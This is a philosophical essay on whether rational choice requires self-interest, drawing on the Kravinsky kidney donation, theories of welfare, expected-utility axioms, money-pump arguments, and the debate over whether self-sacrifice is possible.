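# Is It Rational to Be Self-Interested? Goals, Welfare and Means-End Rationality

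## Rationality, goals and self-interest: the terms of the question

Whether it is rational to be self-interested is an old question in philosophy, and it also bears on economics and on decision theory, the formal study of choice. According to the instrumental theory of rationality, an action is rational when it best satisfies the agent's preferences, whether those are for the agent's own comfort, a stranger's health or the survival of a dying language. According to rational egoism, an action is rational when it best promotes the agent's own good. In much of ordinary life the two views recommend the same acts, since people mostly want things that are good for them. They disagree when an agent knows what would be best for itself but wants something else more.

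Zell Kravinsky, a real-estate investor from the Philadelphia suburbs, is a well-known example. According to Philadelphia magazine's *What if Zell Kravinsky isn't crazy?*, he gave away at least $45 million, mostly to public-health causes, and kept nothing for his retirement. Then, in July 2003, he gave a kidney to a stranger on dialysis. His wife had said she would divorce him over the plan and his parents had begged him to drop it, so he slipped out of the house to have the operation. He told the magazine that he wanted to keep giving even if it brought him poverty, disgrace or an early death.

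He had also worked out roughly what he was risking and for what. BioEdge's *What are real risks for kidney donors?* reports his reasoning that a donor has a 1 in 4,000 chance of dying, so refusing would have meant valuing his own life at 4,000 times a stranger's. If his own life has value V and the stranger's has value W, donating means an expected loss of V/4,000 and a gain of W, so refusing makes sense only if V is greater than 4,000 × W. This calculation assumes that the recipient dies without the kidney and lives with it, and it leaves out pain and everything else short of death.

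Many people in psychiatry and medicine questioned Kravinsky's sanity, according to *Dying to Save Lives*, a paper on the case. But hospitals do not treat the wish to give a kidney to a stranger as proof of incompetence. *Psychiatric Assessment of a Non-Related Altruistic Living Kidney Donor* (Marşap and Ekmekci, 2026) describes the evaluation of a 53-year-old man in Türkiye who had offered a kidney. Such evaluations check that the donor is choosing freely and has the capacity to decide, which would be pointless if no such donor could pass. Other people have also made such donations. In 2021, 473 people in the United States gave a kidney anonymously to a stranger, according to *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (2022).

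Suppose that Kravinsky was competent, that donating his kidney left him worse off than keeping it would have, and that he knew it would. Did he act irrationally?

### Goals, means and the instrumental theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) separates two questions that the word "rational" covers here: whether an agent's attitudes and actions cohere with each other, and what the agent has reason to do, or ought to do. Kravinsky does well on coherence. A newspaper reporter whom he briefly persuaded to donate a kidney too told the magazine, "He's as coherent as you get." But coherence doesn't settle what an agent ought to do. A madman who wanted a nuclear war more than anything, and knew that pressing a certain button would start one, would be perfectly coherent in pressing it. Whether he ought to press it depends on whether reasons come from what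 an agent wants or from what is worth wanting.

Distinguishing final goals from instrumental goals helps to state the instrumental theory exactly. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. Kravinsky wanted surgery only as a way of keeping someone else alive, and if his account of himself is right, that person's survival was one of his final goals. The same instrumental goal can serve very different final goals. If one person wants money to retire early and another wants it to give away, their behavior may look identical for years.

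In *Instrumental Rationality*, Way calls people instrumentally rational when they take necessary and effective means to their ends. Someone who decides to give up smoking but goes on buying cigarettes fails to do this. Almost all philosophers accept that this is part of rationality. The instrumental theory adds that it is all of rationality. As Fehige puts it in *Instrumentalism*, the choice of means can be more or less rational, but the ends themselves cannot. (Philosophers often call this view Humean, after David Hume, though it is doubtful that he held it.) Decision theorists represent an agent's preferences by numbers called utilities, and a higher utility means only that the agent prefers the outcome, not that the agent is better off.

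The instrumental theory has a subjective version, which judges an action by what the agent believes, and an objective version, which judges it by the facts. If a woman wants a gin and tonic and mixes one from a bottle that, unknown to her, contains petrol, she has reason to mix it on the subjective version but not on the objective one. Many apparent conflicts between what people do and what is good for them arise from such mistakes, and better information would remove them. Kravinsky's case is harder because, on the assumptions above, he was not mistaken about anything. On the instrumental theory, donating was rational if saving the stranger mattered more to him than what he gave up and he could not have got what he wanted by giving up less.

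### Three kinds of egoism

Rational egoism gives the opposite answer. It holds that one ought to do an action if and only if, and because, it maximizes one's own welfare over one's whole life. "If and only if" makes the agent's own welfare the sole test. "Because" excludes people who recommend the same acts on other grounds, such as a utilitarian who thinks general happiness would be greatest if everyone looked after themselves. "Over one's whole life" makes it reasonable to sit through a painful hour at the dentist for the sake of later years. The philosopher Derek Parfit calls the view the Self-interest Theory.

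Rational egoism is demanding because it requires people to maximize their self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) mentions the case of someone who can save a drowning person by getting a shirtsleeve wet. If the rescuer would gain nothing, including gratitude, future help or peace of mind, then rational egoism implies that the rescuer ought to keep the sleeve dry. Egoists can reply that rescuers usually do benefit, since people who never help others soon stop getting help themselves, but this reply makes the reason for the rescue depend on the benefit to the rescuer.

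Ethical egoism has the same form, but it is about morality. On this view, one *morally* ought to do an action if and only if, and because, it maximizes one's self-interest. A rational egoist need not accept this, and might grant that morality demands sacrifices but hold that there is no good reason to obey when it does. So ethical egoism is about what morality requires, while the question about Kravinsky's rationality is about what he had reason to do, moral or otherwise.

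Psychological egoism, by contrast, is the factual claim that each person's only ultimate aim is his or her own welfare. It does not imply that people succeed in that aim, or even that they try very hard. A psychological egoist can accept that some people overeat through weakness of will, and that some help others as a means to their own ends. But psychological egoism excludes wanting another person's good as a final goal. Psychological egoists would therefore look for some benefit that Kravinsky was after. They could point to his mother's remark to the magazine that giving was satisfying a need in him, as well as doing good for someone.

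Psychological egoism is a factual claim, and no "ought" follows directly from it. Everyone might pursue only their own welfare without being rationally required to, and rational egoism could be true in a world full of altruists, who would then all be acting against reason. But psychological egoism does affect how much the choice between the instrumental theory and rational egoism matters. If nobody had any final goal except their own welfare, satisfying one's preferences would be nearly the same as promoting one's welfare, and the two theories would rarely disagree about what to do. They could still disagree about timing, as when a person cares about this year's welfare but not about their welfare in old age. Apart from such cases, the theories disagree in practice only to the extent that people want other things for their own sake.

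### What counts as an agent's own good

How far a person's goals can differ from their self-interest also depends on what welfare is. Philosophers use "welfare" and "well-being" for what is ultimately good *for* a person, as opposed to what is morally good or good for someone else. Self-interest is the same notion applied to oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a donation to a development charity, which may be morally good and good for the people who receive the money, but whether it is good for the giver remains an open question.

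Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, a person's goals differ from their self-interest if they want anything besides their own pleasure. To decide whether Kravinsky sacrificed anything, a hedonist would weigh the pain of the operation and the strain on his marriage against the satisfaction he got from donating. The answer is not obvious, because he had fallen into a severe depression after one of his sisters died, and he said that only the thought of doing good in her name had pulled him out.

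Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she wants. On the simplest version, it does not matter what the desire is about. Kravinsky then gained from the donation if he wanted it more than everything he gave up for it, and there is almost no difference between achieving his goals and serving his self-interest. Many desire theorists count only self-regarding desires, those about the agent's own life or experience, such as a desire for one's own pleasure. On that version, a stranger's recovery adds nothing to Kravinsky's welfare even if he wants it, so his goals and his self-interest can differ. Others count only the desires that a person would have with full information.

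Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. On this view, a person's goals and self-interest can differ, since the person may not want what is on the list and may want much that is not. The contents of the list matter a good deal. Socrates, Plato and Aristotle each argued, in different ways, that virtue is at least part of living well. If they were right, a generous act may benefit the person who does it even when that person loses health or money as a result.

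Hybrid theorists combine these ideas. On one version, a person's life goes better only when the person has something on the list, such as friendship or knowledge, and also enjoys or wants it.

Robert Nozick's thought experiment of the experience machine shows that the same choice, made from the same motive, can count as a sacrifice of self-interest on one theory of welfare but not on another. The machine would give people whatever experiences they like best for the rest of their lives, such as that of writing a great novel, and they would never know that the experiences were unreal. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, because they want to write a novel and not just to feel as if they had. A hedonist would say that a person who refuses a more pleasant life on the machine has put a goal ahead of self-interest. A desire theorist could deny this, because the desire to write the novel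 would have gone unfulfilled on the machine.

### Four combinations

Instrumental rationality concerns how well a person's means fit their goals, and selfishness concerns what those goals are, so a person can be one without being the other. The statistician Andrew Gelman made this point in a blog post, *Rational != Self-interested* (2014), with an example of each combination. "Selfish" here describes only the goal and implies no blame.

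| | Selfish: the final goal is the agent's own welfare | Unselfish: the final goal is something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational** | Putting one's savings into index funds, as a sensible route to long-term returns | Giving thousands of dollars to a charity recommended by GiveWell, an organization that evaluates charities |
| **Irrational** | Day trading on tips from dubious websites and slowly losing one's money in commissions | Rushing into a burning building to save a pet goldfish that would have died in two days anyway |

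Gelman adds that both dimensions are matters of degree and concedes that people could argue about the examples, of which the goldfish is the most arguable. On the instrumental theory, there is nothing wrong with caring about a goldfish. The rescue is irrational only if the owner cares more about staying alive than about two more days for the fish, which is presumably the case. The day trader shows that "self-interested" can describe either an aim or a result, since he aims at his own good but damages it. Kravinsky aimed at someone else's good, but according to the magazine he would probably make money from the publicity, which had helped him launch an investment fund (he said his commissions would go into a charitable trust).

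Gelman was responding to the economist Chris House, who had written that economic choices are "guided by self-interest" and, a few lines later, that rationality means choosing on the basis of one's own preferences. These claims are easy to confuse, but they differ because my own preferences can be about somebody else. Gelman objects to stretching "selfish" to cover everything a person wants to do, including giving a kidney to a stranger, one of his examples. The word would then no longer distinguish one act from another, just as nobody would need the word "red" if everything were red.

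An act with an unselfish goal can still be criticized as a poor means to that goal. One of Gelman's readers described a friend who resents being asked about the payback time of his solar panels, since nobody asks that about a hot tub. The friend is willing to pay to pollute less, so whether he gets his money back is beside the point. The reader also imagined a ten-million-dollar car that runs without fossil fuels, and another reader replied that anyone who wanted lower emissions could achieve far more with the money by paying neighbors to give up their SUVs. That reply accepts the goal and criticizes the means. The writer who profiled Kravinsky likewise questioned his means, asking why he would start a fund when he could make another $45 million and give that away. Paul Fink, a psychiatrist at Temple University, objected to the goal itself. He spoke of "real pathology" in response to Kravinsky's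 talk of giving up his second kidney, and with it his life, for someone able to do more good. The instrumental theory allows that objection only if the wish conflicts with other things Kravinsky wanted more.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, also separates rationality from self-interest in *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*. He describes instrumental rationality as choosing actions that lead to outcomes ranked higher in one's preferences, and sometimes calls this "winning". He adds that winning "doesn't mean 'winning at others' expense,'" because people's values include other people. Where the word "rational" causes confusion, he advises speakers to use a narrower one. For example, describing a person who flees while a child is on the railroad tracks as doing the "self-benefiting" thing leaves open whether fleeing was rational. The narrower word clarifies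 the vocabulary but doesn't settle the dispute, because a rational egoist can accept it and still claim that one always ought to do the self-benefiting thing.

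## What decision theory requires of preferences

Decision theory gives the instrumental theory an exact form. In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved its central result, that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions, called axioms, chooses as if maximizing the average value of a number, the agent's utility. The axioms do not support rational egoism, because none of them requires agents to care about their own good. Many economists have nevertheless written about utility as if it were the agent's own good.

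### The axioms and the theorem

The axioms concern preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so a sure thing is a lottery with only one outcome. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines a final outcome as "a description of the world that captures everything that the agent cares about". So a stranger's recovery is part of the outcome for anyone who cares about it.

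In the table, X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ∼ Y means that the agent is indifferent between them. X ≻ Y, used later, means that the agent strictly prefers X to Y. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z yields X with probability p and Z otherwise.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries, if only to be indifferent between them | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
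| Transitivity | If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then the agent likes X at least as much as Z | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Continuity | If Y ranks between X and Z, the agent is indifferent between Y and some mixture of X and Z | If X ≽ Y ≽ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ∼ Y for some p from 0 to 1 |
| Independence | Mixing X and Y with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves their ranking unchanged | X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any p above 0 and up to 1 |

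All four requirements have critics. Completeness requires a verdict on every pair of options, but people often have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality does not require completeness, and most decision theorists ask only that an agent could fill in the gaps in her preferences without violating transitivity or the other requirements.

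Continuity rules out treating one thing as infinitely more important than another. In Gustafsson's example, a person violates continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar. Independence rules out letting something two options share affect which one is preferred. If a donor would rather fund clinic X than clinic Y, she should still prefer X after learning that a coin toss may cancel her gift whichever clinic she picks. Disputes about these requirements concern how far an agent must be able to compare things and how it may treat risk, and an egoist or an altruist could take either side.

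Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. For a lottery X that yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, this is

EU(X) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and X ≽ Y if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). Demski, who writes on AI alignment, summarizes the result by describing rational decision-making as best-average-case decision-making. The average in question is an average of utility, which need not be an average of money or happiness.

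The proof also shows where the utility numbers come from. In the simple case where the agent has a best and a worst outcome, these get utilities of 1 and 0. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between any outcome in the middle and some lottery over the best and the worst. The middle outcome's utility is the probability of the best outcome in that lottery. By independence, the agent is also indifferent when each outcome in a more complicated lottery is replaced with its matching lottery. After all the replacements, only the best and worst outcomes are left, so the agent prefers whichever lottery gives the best one a higher probability, and that probability equals the original lottery's expected utility.

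Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that the probabilities in their version can be read as objective chances, whereas other theorists, including the statistician Leonard Savage, treat them as degrees of belief. Savage's 1954 version starts from preferences among acts whose results depend on facts the agent is unsure of, and derives both the utilities and the probabilities from those preferences. Suppose nobody has measured how often a treatment works. If a donor is indifferent between winning a prize if the treatment works and winning the same prize if a fair coin lands heads, her degree of belief that it works is one half.

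Neither version has an axiom about the agent's welfare. A perfectly selfish man can have preferences that satisfy all the axioms. If we swap his fortunes with his neighbor's in every outcome he ranks, and otherwise leave the ranking unchanged, we get the preferences of a man wholly devoted to his neighbor. These preferences also satisfy the axioms, because the axioms apply only to the pattern of the ranking. So the axioms require neither selfishness nor unselfishness.

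### A donor who is certain to lose

Suppose a woman can spend her savings on treatment for a stranger who will not recover without it. Her first preference is that the stranger is cured and she is poor. Her second is that the stranger is not cured and she is comfortable, and her third is that the stranger is not cured and she is poor anyway. Her own welfare is 10 if she is comfortable and 6 if she is poor, whether or not the stranger recovers.

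We assign her best outcome a utility of 1 and her worst a utility of 0. To find the utility of the middle outcome, we offer her a choice between keeping her savings for certain and a lottery that leaves her poor for certain but gives the stranger a probability p of being cured. She takes the lottery if p is 0.9 and keeps her savings if p is 0.1. At some value of p in between, she has no preference. If that value is 0.4, the utility of staying comfortable is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4.

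Now suppose that the actual treatment works half the time. Paying for it has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, compared with 0.4 for keeping the money, so it is rational for her to pay. But she knows that paying will reduce her welfare from 10 to 6 whether or not the treatment works. An egoist in her position would compare 10 with 6 and keep the savings, however good the treatment was. The egoist's preferences can also satisfy the axioms.

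If the treatment worked only 30% of the time, paying would be a mistake. The cost to her welfare would still be 4 units, so that cannot be what makes the difference. By her own preferences, she would be giving up something with a utility of 0.4 for a gamble with an expected utility of 0.3. This is how an altruist can be irrational on the instrumental theory, and it is a more exact version of the complaint that a generous person could have done more good with the money. (Economists have also tested in experiments whether people's giving is consistent enough for a utility function to describe it.)

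The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change which lottery has the highest expected utility. The third column of this table multiplies the donor's utilities by 10 and adds 6.

| Outcome | Utility | Same utilities, rescaled | Her own welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger cured, she is poor | 1 | 16 | 6 |
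| Not cured, she is comfortable | 0.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Not cured, she is poor | 0 | 6 | 6 |

On the new scale, paying for the treatment that works half the time has an expected utility of 11 and keeping the money has a utility of 10, so the advice is still to pay. Utility doesn't measure how well off she is, even though two of the rescaled numbers happen to equal her welfare. The number in the first row differs from her welfare, and no other scale would make every row match, because she prefers that the stranger be cured even when her own welfare is 6 either way.

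### The two meanings of "utility"

People who hear that rational agents maximize their utility often conclude that rational agents act in their own interest. John Broome (1991) traces the word's history in *Utility*. In plain English it means usefulness. Jeremy Bentham narrowed it to an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness, and the economist W. S. Jevons adopted Bentham's definition in the 1870s. After Jevons, economists came to use "utility" for the good that an object produces, so a person's utility was that person's own good.

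In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Edgeworth combined this vocabulary with what he called the first principle of economics, that every agent is moved only by self-interest. He thought people in general were partly concerned for others, but he considered the assumption suitable for analyzing contracts and war. Anyone who makes this assumption has little need to distinguish what people pursue from what is good for them.

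In the 20th century, economists gave "utility" a second meaning, the technical one that it has in the theorem. But they also went on using the word for a person's good. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, points to formulas that judge a whole society by adding up its members' "utilities", which make sense as ethics only if utility is well-being. The two uses together make a bad argument look like a good one:

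1. Rational people maximize their utility.
2. A person's utility is that person's own good.
3. So rational people maximize their own good.

The first premise is true if "utility" represents preferences, and the second is true if it means a quantity of good. No single meaning makes both true by definition. For the donor who pays for the treatment, the first premise is about the 0.5 and the second is about the 6. Chris House shifted between the same two meanings when he described consumers' utility maximization as "a purely subjective assessment of well-being", in the passage that Gelman criticized in *Rational != Self-interested*.

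Broome argues that it is also a mistake to treat utility as a measure of how much good a person gets, even if she is entirely selfish. Suppose a person's good is measured by the hours she spends thinking about philosophy, and she cares about nothing else. She can have one hour for certain or a gamble with equal chances of two hours and none. The expected amount of good is one hour either way, but the axioms allow her to prefer the certain hour. If her utility is the square root of her good, the certain hour has a utility of 1 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.71. Her utility goes up whenever her good does, but it doesn't measure the amount of good because it also reflects her attitude to risk.

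In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that one could replace von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale with its square, and describe the same person as maximizing the expected square root of the new number. He concluded that their scale is convenient but has no special ethical significance. John Harsanyi disagreed and argued that the scale shows how much subjective importance a person attaches to various goals. Broome thinks the name "utility" misled Harsanyi, though he allows that there is a better defense of Harsanyi's conclusion. Even if Harsanyi was right about importance, his argument would not make the donor an egoist, because the stranger's recovery, though very important to her, does her no good.

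Broome's remedy is to stop using "utility" for a person's good, since "good" and "well-being" already mean that. The mathematics can also be applied explicitly to a person's good by reading the relation in the axioms as betterness instead of preference, an option that the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Decision Theory and Rationality* discusses. If X ≽ Y means "X is at least as good for the donor as Y", the resulting utilities represent her good, and staying comfortable ranks first. A rational egoist could use decision theory this way to work out what egoism recommends under uncertainty. But the egoist would need a separate argument that people ought to choose by what is better for them rather than by what they prefer.

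### Do money pumps assume that the agent cares about money?

The theorem describes what follows if someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, but it gives no reason why they should. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, emphasizes that a theorem of this kind has no implications by itself about whether other people can exploit an agent who violates the axioms. Philosophers use money-pump arguments to argue that such an agent can be exploited. Since these arguments involve an agent losing money, they might seem to reintroduce self-interest.

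Gustafsson's opening example is set in 1955. A university dean has three contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate, who holds contract A, prefers A to B and B to C because in each case the added prestige outweighs the slightly lower salary. But he prefers C to A because C pays a lot more. For a $20 bribe each time, the dean lets him exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The candidate now holds A again but has lost $60, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

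A candidate who saw the offers coming would not be so easy to exploit. He would take C and stop there, since moving on to B would lead him to A with less money, which he likes less than C. Gustafsson therefore gives a version that works on people who think ahead. The dean announces that the candidate can pay $20 now to keep A and hear no more offers. If he refuses, the dean will offer him B in exchange for A, and if he refuses that too, the dean will offer him C in exchange for A. The candidate reasons backward:

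1. At the last offer he would take C, since he prefers it to A.
2. Refusing B therefore means ending up with C, and he prefers B, so he would take B.
3. Refusing to pay now therefore means ending up with B, and he prefers A to B even after paying $20.

So he pays $20 to keep a contract he could have kept for free by turning down every offer. According to Gustafsson, the first payment is reasonable given the candidate's preferences, but the preferences themselves are irrational.

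The argument applies to anything a person cares about, not only money. Gustafsson's principle is that it is irrational to knowingly give up something you care about for what you could have kept without giving up anything. Suppose a trustee on a fixed salary has 1,000 doses of a medicine to send to one of three villages. She prefers village A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough that she would give up one dose to switch. After three switches, the medicine is going to the village she started with, and 997 doses are left. The trustee is no worse off herself, but she has served her own unselfish goal less well, since three people who might have had the medicine will go without.

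The dean's scheme might even fail against a complete altruist. If the candidate thought that $20 did exactly as much good in the dean's pocket as in his own, he would not count handing it over as a loss. The dean would have to demand something that the candidate did regard as a loss, such as burning the $20. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the argument assumes that the agent can give up some amount of another good along with each exchange, and that each preferred exchange is worth some such loss to the agent. Critics can reject these assumptions for particular preferences, but neither assumes that the agent is selfish.

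On Gustafsson's view, a set of preferences that would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation is irrational in every situation. The money pump is not a warning about one's finances, since few people will ever meet such a dean and Gustafsson says explicitly that he is not trying to show that orderly preferences are useful. A rational egoist might prefer a practical version of the argument, in which cyclical preferences are bad because they lose the agent money. On that version, cyclical preferences would be fine in a person whom nobody ever tried to exploit.

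The classic money pump covers only cycles of strict preference, as Mongin (2012) observes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, so it does not establish the whole of transitivity. Suppose each cup in a row of 1,000 cups of coffee has one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighboring cups may be indifferent between each cup and the next, but prefer the first cup to the last. This violates transitivity, but most of the exchanges are between cups that the drinker likes equally, so nobody can charge for them. Gustafsson has extended the argument to such cases by replacing the options with lotteries. He also claims to have compelling money-pump arguments for completeness and independence, and an argument for continuity that is almost a money pump. Those arguments depend on further assumptions, which opponents can dispute.

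Some philosophers answer that an agent with cyclical preferences could escape by making a plan and sticking to it. The candidate could decide at the start to refuse every offer, and go home with contract A and all his money. Gustafsson objects that when the last offer comes, the candidate still prefers C to A, so sticking to the plan means acting against his own preference. The candidate might reply that he also cares about sticking to his plans and prefers "A, as planned" to "C, after breaking my plan", so refusing the offer doesn't go against his preferences. Gustafsson answers that it is irrational to care about sticking to a plan for its own sake once the reasons for making it are gone. He concedes that this goes beyond a purely formal decision theory, which places no limits on what people may care about.

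### Can redescription excuse any choice?

Broome turns this difficulty into a general objection in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). A Humean, in his sense, believes that no preference is irrational on its own. A moderate Humean, unlike an extreme one, adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, or preferring the act with the worse result when one has no intrinsic preference between the acts. Anyone who accepts the instrumental theory and treats the axioms of decision theory as requirements of rationality is a moderate Humean. Broome argues that this position is unstable.

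His example is a man called Maurice, who chooses staying at home over visiting Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home. These preferences seem to form a cycle, but Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, and not if he could only have gone to Rome. He therefore sees four outcomes where an observer saw three, and he ranks them without a cycle. From best to worst, they are: staying at home instead of going to Rome, visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home instead of mountaineering.

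Maurice's explanation is quite sensible, but anybody could give one like it. The candidate in the dean's office could claim that a full professorship he has regained is different from one he never gave up. If the description of every outcome includes the alternatives that were available, no outcome appears in two different choices, and no series of pairwise choices can form a cycle. Transitivity would still apply to preferences between outcomes that nobody could ever choose between, such as the two ways Maurice might stay at home, but it would no longer forbid any pattern of actual choices.

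To prevent this, Broome proposes that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's two ways of staying at home might pass this test because one of them is cowardly. Signing a contract at noon and signing it a minute later would presumably fail. But the test depends on some preferences being irrational in themselves, which Humeans deny. Broome concludes that moderate Humeans must either become extreme Humeans, who accept any pattern of choices, or stop being Humeans.

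Even if Broome is right, his argument does not support the rule that would help a rational egoist, which is that outcomes count as different only if they differ in the agent's own welfare. Under that rule, "Stranger cured, I am poor" and "not cured, I am poor" would count as the same outcome, because both give the donor a welfare of 6, and paying for the treatment would be a pure loss. But Broome's argument implies at most that there must be some limit on which differences people may care about. A limit that excluded caring about one minute's delay in signing a contract would still allow the donor to care about the stranger. The egoist would need a separate argument that another person's recovery is not worth caring about for its own sake.

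One reply to Broome is that he expects decision theory to settle a question that must be answered before the theory can be applied. According to *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, the standard theory assumes that the description of a choice captures everything relevant to the agent, so it implies nothing about whether that description is legitimate. Once Maurice has settled whether he cares only about the destination or also about being a coward, the axioms apply to his preferences as usual. On this view, the axioms still constrain preferences under any given description, but we still need to explain what makes one description better than another.

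The philosopher James Dreier suggests that the answer depends on what the agent cares about. If Maurice really cares about the difference between staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering and staying at home when he could not, his preferences are rational. If he never noticed the apparent cycle, or noticed it but did not care about this difference, they are irrational. A Humean can accept this, since the right description of Maurice's options depends on his concerns, and the Humean does not have to criticize those concerns.

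We can also test some excuses. Gustafsson notes that Maurice can reasonably mind the cowardice but not the list of alternatives, and we can separate the two. Suppose Maurice has just come back from a much harder climb, so that nobody, including Maurice, would think him a coward for staying at home. If he still prefers mountaineering to staying at home then, his excuse fails and his preferences are genuinely cyclic.

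Observers often can't run such a test, and choices alone may not reveal what somebody cares about. The economist Amartya Sen has made a related criticism of consistency as a standard of rationality. Suppose the donor does pay for the treatment that works only 30% of the time. An onlooker could say she wanted to have tried, and assign her a higher utility for trying and failing than for never trying. But this shows that she made no mistake only if she does value having tried. If all she wants from the payment is the stranger's recovery, she has accepted a 30% chance when she needed at least 40% for the sacrifice to be worthwhile, and she can work that out even if the onlooker can't.

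## Whether getting what one wants is always in one's interest

The woman who spent her savings on a stranger's treatment went from a welfare of 10 to a welfare of 6. A critic could refuse to accept those numbers. She preferred a chance of curing the stranger to keeping her money, so perhaps paying was best for her after all. The critic's argument is:

1. Whenever people act voluntarily, they do what they most want to do.
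2. A person's welfare consists in getting what he or she wants.
3. So whenever people act voluntarily and know the facts, they do what is best for them.

This argument depends on the desire theory of welfare, not on the word "utility", and many philosophers hold that theory for independent reasons. If the argument is sound, nobody who knows the facts can have goals that conflict with their self-interest, and the instrumental theory and rational egoism imply the same thing about every informed choice.

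### Two soldiers and a grenade

Psychological egoists need an argument like this when they can't find a selfish motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save the people around him. If anyone could have asked him why, he would probably have said that he wanted to save them or that it was his duty. An egoist may suspect that he was really escaping years of guilt. That may be true of some people who give up their lives, but there is no reason to think it is true of all of them. And a man who expects to feel guilty about staying alive may already want to do what is right, which is not a desire about himself. (Psychologists have tested explanations of this kind in experiments.)

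The argument removes the need to look for a hidden motive. The soldier did what he most wanted to do, so if self-interest is the satisfaction of all one's preferences, he acted in his own interest. But by that definition, everyone who acts on purpose acts in their own interest. Psychological egoism becomes trivially true, because no behavior could count as evidence against it. Egoists meant to offer a factual theory of human motives, which observation could in principle refute.

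Now suppose another soldier pushes a comrade onto the grenade to save himself. He also does what he most wants, so on the trivial version of egoism the two soldiers are equally selfish. Almost everyone sees a large difference between them, and we can't describe it if "self-interested" applies to both.

Even if the argument were sound, it would not show what either soldier was aiming at. Von Kriegstein (2018), in *Scales for Scope*, distinguishes wanting something for oneself from benefiting when one gets it. Many parents want their children to prosper for the children's sake, and are better off when they do. Similarly, saving his comrades might have been good for the soldier even if that was not why he did it. So the argument shows at most that informed people always do what is best for them, not that they are selfish.

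That conclusion would still be a problem for rational egoists, who presumably want to say that Kravinsky should have kept his kidney. But if whatever an informed person most wants to do is best for that person, egoists can never criticize an informed choice and can only advise people to get the facts right.

### Overvold's argument from self-sacrifice

In *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, Overvold (1980) turned this reasoning into an objection to the desire theory. Several philosophers had identified a person's self-interest with what the person would most want to do, all things considered, given complete information. They counted altruistic desires as well as desires for things like a good meal. Overvold pointed out that this makes self-sacrifice impossible. An act of self-sacrifice must be voluntary, and the agent must know that some alternative would have been better for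 him. (Overvold notes that people usually reserve the word for large losses, but his argument doesn't require this.) On the theories he was criticizing, an informed agent who acts voluntarily always does what is best for him, so no act can meet both conditions.

His example is a father who wants more than anything else to send his four sons to an expensive private college. His only real asset is a huge life insurance policy. He kills himself and makes it look like an accident, and all four sons finish college and live happy lives. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, adds that if the father had lived, his sons would have had decent but less rewarding lives. The father would have felt guilty from time to time, but he would have got over it and had a long and satisfying life. The father knows all this when he decides.

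The father seems to have given up a good life for his sons. But he was fully informed and preferred to die, so the theory implies that dying was best for him and that he sacrificed nothing. It implies the same about anyone else who seems to make a sacrifice. Richard Brandt, who had defended one of the theories the objection applied to, accepted it. Heathwood lists ten philosophers who have made the same objection or a similar one, including Amartya Sen, who had already accused the desire theory of "definitional egoism" in 1977.

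A defender of the desire theory might reply that the father acted from duty and not because he wanted to. Overvold answers that he uses "want" broadly enough to cover any motive, so a person who acts from duty wants to do his duty. On this definition, people always do what they most want, but it is less obvious that getting what one wants is always in one's interest.

### Two ways of counting desires

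Heathwood argues that a desire theory can count the father's death as a sacrifice without excluding any of his desires, as long as it uses them differently. Overvold attacked a version that Heathwood calls Life Preferentism, which says that the best life for a person is the one they prefer when choosing, or would prefer with full information. This is a natural idea. Someone booking a flight, for example, compares prices, departure times and layovers, and assumes that the flight he ends up preferring is the best one for him.

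Heathwood prefers a version he calls Desire Satisfactionism, which evaluates a life by adding up all the person's desires that are satisfied during it and subtracting those that go unsatisfied. A desire counts as satisfied if what the person wants happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied. Most desire theorists also give more weight to stronger desires, as Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*.

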